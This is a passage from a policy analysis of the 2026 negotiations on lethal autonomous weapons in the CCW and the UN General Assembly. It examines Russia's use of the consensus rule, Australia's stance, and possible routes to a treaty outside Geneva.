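So Russia used the consensus rule to bargain over who could speak as well as what states decided. Campaigners can't stop a decision. They influence the talks by persuading delegates, proposing wording and publicising which country is objecting, so they depend on being able to attend.

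### What the Group agreed in September 2026

Support for negotiating grew quickly in the Group's last year. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 supporters at the end of 2025, another 26 at the March 2026 session, and four more at the final session, which began on 31 August. The total of 76 states included 70 CCW members, about 55 percent of the membership. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, but Ireland also told the preparatory meeting that a majority of member states had called for negotiations.

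Under the consensus rule, a majority is not enough to adopt a treaty. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight opposed one, and five had not declared a position. Australia was the sixth most frequent speaker.

The Group nevertheless adopted a report by consensus at the end of its final session, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The agreed elements contain:

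- a working description of what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which had eluded the Group for years;
- confirmation that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons;
- a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with that law, with some measures for achieving it;
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on people being able to understand its likely effects;
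- provisions on responsibility and accountability.

In den Bosch called this "a monumental result", but Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version of the rolling text. Ireland said the text had also lost ethical considerations and legal reviews of modified weapons. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a person authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets.

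The most serious gaps for Byrne's proposal concern two bans. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the final text left unresolved a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and dropped a ban on unpredictable ones, despite broad support. Van Rooijen's March 2025 statement shows that an earlier draft addressed the targeting of people indirectly, by limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. In August 2026, the ICRC was asking states to add similar wording.

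Delegates disagreed about whether the elements contained prohibitions. France saw clear prohibitions on some weapons and rules for others, while Cuba regretted that they lacked this two-part approach. France was probably counting statements of what existing law forbids as prohibitions. These statements would be useful in a treaty, but they are not the new bans Byrne wants.

The result is still evidence that the CCW can deliver something. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel accepted a common description of the weapons and a statement that their use requires human judgment and control. These countries are among those whose agreement would matter most. But the elements are general and not binding, and the ICRC said they lacked the specific operational guidance that developers and users of these weapons need. The consensus rule had shaped the text before anyone cast a veto, because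 supporters of stronger wording had to give it up to get any report.

### Three positions on the next mandate

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It also wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion, and called it counterproductive to take the subject to any other international body.

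The United States sounded more flexible. It asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions, and it spoke of developing an instrument. Its priorities were to clarify how existing law applies and to have states voluntarily share information about their practice. None of this committed it to a protocol. Asking for more time for technical work is reasonable because the weapons are so complicated, but more time also suits a government that would rather not have a treaty.

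Peru was in a delicate position because its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons at the review conference. Speaking for itself, Peru said the time was right to turn the agreed elements into more specific provisions on which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, under a mandate balanced enough to win broad support. On 23 October, Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, leading to a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, made a rival proposal for a faster schedule, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also wanted a one-year deadline.

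Australia did not speak in the preparatory session on autonomous weapons, although 26 other member states did.

### The November 2026 review conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Schialer's proposal had the backing of a clear majority. The fullest account of what happened to it is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but his description of the successive drafts is detailed:

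| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
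| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty had given up the guarantee of a protocol before the 2:00 draft. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", so both were removed. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but his account is less clear about what the United States did in the last hours. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

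The Group now has two years to draw up the instrument, whereas its 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. Løvold reported in October that Russia and the United States preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. The new mandate also goes beyond the forum for discussion that Russia had requested in September, so the opponents of a treaty did not get everything they wanted. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward.

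Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. His pessimism has some basis. The states have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and turning it into a protocol would take another consensus decision, which either Russia or the United States could stop. Even if the Group finishes on time, it could produce a document that many governments follow but that binds none of them. In den Bosch had told Reuters in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that technological developments would overtake states if they waited.

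A large group of states wanted to negotiate a treaty, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Byrne had complained of this problem with the consensus rule in 2023, and this time the evidence against Russia is much more specific. Unless Russia changes its position, the CCW seems unlikely to adopt the bans Byrne wants, though it may well produce more agreed text on human control.

It is not clear what Australia argued for at the conference, so its conduct there doesn't yet show whether the government meant what Penny Wong told the Security Council. Byrne is not known to have responded to the result. Van Rooijen, speaking for the global coalition, said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk while armed forces are already using the technology.

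## The General Assembly resolutions and negotiating outside the consensus rule

At the UN General Assembly, Russia and the United States have one vote each and no veto. All 193 UN members take part, compared with 128 in the CCW, and a majority can adopt a resolution. But as Computer Weekly explained after the first resolution on autonomous weapons, only the Security Council's resolutions are binding, and most others serve to build consensus. The Assembly can urge but not force the CCW to start negotiations. It can also call a conference to write a treaty, though that treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

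Member states vote on each resolution twice. The First Committee, where every member has a seat, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The totals differ slightly, and campaigners' headlines often use the committee's total.

### The resolutions from 2023 to 2026

In 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. The committee has adopted a resolution every year since.

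| Year | Main request | First Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on countries' views | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| 2024 | Two days of consultations in New York, open to every state | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining |
| 2025 | Work in the CCW towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
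| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining |

The number of votes in favour has hardly changed, which is some progress because the requests have become more ambitious. The five votes against in 2026 came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold.

In the full Assembly, the 2023 resolution received 152 votes in favour, and the 2024 resolution passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Attendance probably explains part of the increase. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the five extra yes votes since the committee stage came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

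Byrne says Australia voted for the 2025 resolution in the First Committee. It did not vote against the 2026 one, though it may have abstained. The coalition's announcements for 2023 and 2024 give vote totals but not Australia's vote. Its announcements for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all list New Zealand as a co-sponsor, but not Australia.

Australia voted yes in 2025 while still rejecting a new treaty, so the Assembly totals overstate support for what Byrne wants. A better measure is the number of countries that had expressed support for a legally binding instrument by August 2026, which was 130 according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Some of those 130 might still want to negotiate only in the CCW.

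### The 2026 target and Byrne's summit brief

The first resolution requested little, but it put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, as Stop Killer Robots noted in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026 in his 2023 policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*. He repeated this in a joint appeal with the president of the ICRC in October 2023, and again in the report the resolution requested. In that report he called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed", according to Stop Killer Robots.

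Support also grew outside the regular UN meetings. More than 1,000 representatives from 144 countries attended a conference in Vienna in April 2024, after regional meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Most of the regional meetings issued communiqués calling for urgent negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

In her August 2024 brief, Byrne argued that Australia should use the UN Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders that September, to advocate a new legally binding instrument. Governments were still negotiating the summit's outcome document, the Pact for the Future. The Pact fell well short of the treaty Byrne wanted. It directed states to advance their discussions of autonomous weapons with urgency, as Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024) reported.

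States missed the original 2026 target for concluding negotiations. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the target as a deadline for launching negotiations, but states did not meet that either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November 2026 mandate a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Campaigners will also lose a prominent ally when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

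### Australia and the New York consultations

By autumn 2024, many governments had told Guterres they were frustrated that years of talks in Geneva had brought no notable progress, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In response, the 2024 resolution set up two days of talks open to every UN member, but it didn't start negotiations. The coalition Stop Killer Robots said in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few highly militarised states, which it did not name, had demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope.

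SafeGround did name one state, writing in its 2025 primer that "certain states, including Australia" sought to narrow the resolution. It did not say which changes Australia requested, so this is a campaign group's accusation rather than an established fact. The accusation has some circumstantial support. The final text required the consultations to support the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, and Australia later welcomed similar wording, which shows that it liked the restriction but not that it had asked for it.

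Ninety-six states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. The meetings were meant to cover subjects that had received less attention in Geneva, such as human rights, ethics and security, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies could also take part.

Australia delivered a joint statement for 21 states, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The states treated the meeting mainly as a chance to tell other countries about the work in Geneva and invite them to join the CCW. They argued that a process outside the Group "would take us backwards rather than forwards", because the Group has the military, technical and legal expertise. They also called the Group the best chance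 of an outcome that all states might accept.

Some of the countries behind this statement had supported action in the Assembly. Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg had co-sponsored the 2023 resolution, and Luxembourg had hosted one of the regional conferences. A government can want the Assembly to press the CCW without wanting the Assembly to replace it. The ICRC also took this approach in 2026, when it asked states to call for negotiations in a First Committee resolution and then launch them at the review conference.

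After the consultations, the coalition asked for another meeting in New York and a more ambitious resolution, but got neither in 2025. Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the new text only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Byrne was more interested in Australia's conduct. She reported that Australia had joined a group of states insisting that any negotiations "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome", and that its brief comments on autonomous weapons concerned the Group's work, not the weapons' risks.

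The committee adopted the 2026 resolution on 29 October, less than three weeks before the review conference opened. The vote was the clearest test so far of whether a large majority in the General Assembly could influence the CCW. The majority did not sway the conference, which would not even agree to use the word "negotiate". Neither Byrne nor SafeGround is known to have commented on the vote.

### Two routes to a treaty

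The Assembly could do more than ask the CCW to act. It could set up its own negotiations, in roughly these steps:

1. Supporters propose a resolution that calls a conference and sets its purpose, dates and voting rules.
2. The First Committee and then the full Assembly adopt the resolution by a vote. If the Assembly treats the matter as an important question, it needs two-thirds of the states voting for or against.
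3. The conference negotiates a text, and if it cannot reach consensus, a large enough majority adopts the text anyway.
4. Countries sign and ratify the treaty, which takes effect after an agreed number have done so.

States produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in this way. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to hold a negotiating conference, which adopted the treaty the following July by 122 votes to one. The treaty took effect in 2021. Neither Australia nor any nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

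The voting rules in the first step matter because the Assembly can also require a conference to work by consensus. It did so for the Arms Trade Treaty, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text in March 2013. Supporters took it back to the Assembly, which adopted it by a vote a few days later.

Willing states could instead start their own process outside the Assembly. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is the obvious model for the Australian campaign, since SafeGround began as part of the landmine movement and Byrne lists landmines among the weapons that states have dealt with by treaty. In May 1996, CCW members agreed only to tighten restrictions on mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted a text, interested states discussed it at a series of meetings, and a conference in Oslo adopted the treaty in September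 1997.

The organisers let only governments that had endorsed the goal of a ban participate fully in Oslo, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended but wanted exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. Australia was among the 122 countries that signed the treaty in December. If the conference had required consensus, the United States could have insisted on its exceptions or blocked the treaty.

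An Assembly conference is open to everyone from the start, so a government that dislikes the result cannot easily say it had no chance to influence it. However, even when nobody can veto a proposal, sponsors who want a large vote may weaken it, as happened with the 2024 resolution. A group of willing states can insist on stronger rules, but its treaty may end up with fewer members. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise lists the legitimacy of a process and participation in its results as separate considerations.

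Neither process has started for autonomous weapons. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects the decision to depend on the next two years in Geneva. He says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. He calls this possible alternative an "Oslo Process", after the talks Norway launched in 2007 that led to a treaty banning cluster munitions. If states wait until 2028, armed forces may by then have bought more of the weapons and come to rely on them.

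### A treaty without the main military powers

The usual objection to leaving the CCW is that the countries building the most advanced weapons would stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Byrne names China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries pushing ahead. If none of them joined, the treaty would not directly restrain the armed forces that worry her most. It could also leave its members at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignored the rules.

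Supporters reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among countries that never join. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots argued that if some states refuse to take part, those that still value international law should go ahead without them, partly to protect existing norms. Byrne's point about shared standards within AUKUS is weaker for such a treaty, because the United States would probably not join.

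The history of landmines gives each side some support. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it has used almost no antipersonnel mines since 1991. Stigma may be part of the reason, although mines were also less useful in the wars it was fighting. In 2024 the United States supplied antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia had been laying them in large numbers. The next year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. All five had joined Australia's statement in New York. A norm can still be useful if it weakens when its members feel threatened, but governments on Russia's border would probably be reluctant to give up a new weapon that Russia was keeping.

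Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons than against mines. A mine stays in the ground, where anyone can find it, and a minefield injures civilians for years after a war. After a drone strike, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target. It is hard to shame a country for using a banned weapon without reliable evidence that it did.

A treaty without the great powers would still bind its members' own armed forces and arms industries. Byrne lists four Australian companies that are adding autonomy to weapons: Cyborg Dynamics, C2 Robotics, DefendTex and Skyborne Technologies. If Australia joined a treaty that banned developing and producing certain weapons, those companies could not make them in Australia, even for an American customer. This restriction also gives the Australian government a reason to hesitate.

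The value of a partial treaty therefore depends on the alternative. A CCW protocol that Russia and the United States accepted would probably do more good than a stronger treaty without them, even if the protocol's rules were fairly modest. But the evidence of November 2026 suggests that such a protocol is unlikely soon. A treaty among willing states looks much better than two more years of talks and perhaps some voluntary guidelines.

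### Calling for another forum while criticising Australia in this one

In its 2025 primer, Byrne's organisation, SafeGround, says that "no decisive progress can be made in the CCW". It asks Australia to stop promoting only the Geneva Group and to support a binding instrument "in an inclusive forum". Byrne's criticism of Australia in February 2026 for not endorsing the 44-state paper seems inconsistent with this position, because the paper proposed to negotiate in the CCW.

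The two positions are compatible if Byrne was testing Australia's sincerity. If Australia won't back negotiations even in the forum it prefers, it probably objects to binding rules rather than to the venue. This argument holds even if Byrne expected Russia to block the negotiations. It also fits the coalition's August 2026 advice that the choice of forum matters less than getting started.

Still, Australia's refusal to sign the 44-state paper did little damage to the talks themselves, because one more signature would not have removed Russia's veto. Australia's resistance to other forums matters more. An Assembly conference would have a better chance of including countries with advanced armed forces and arms industries if Australia and the other 20 states behind the May 2025 statement supported it.

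The coalition has also suggested a way to use the CCW without first getting consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all members for their views, and if a majority of at least 65 agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. By August 2026, 66 CCW members had said they were ready to negotiate from the Group's draft, so supporters might have the majority they need.

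This would be close to SafeGround's inclusive forum while keeping the negotiations in the framework that Australia prefers. However, Article 8 also says that states must adopt a new protocol the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it still had a veto over the final text. Even so, an Article 8 proposal would require Australia to address Byrne's question more directly than the 44-state paper did, because Australia would have to say whether it agreed to a negotiating conference under the CCW.
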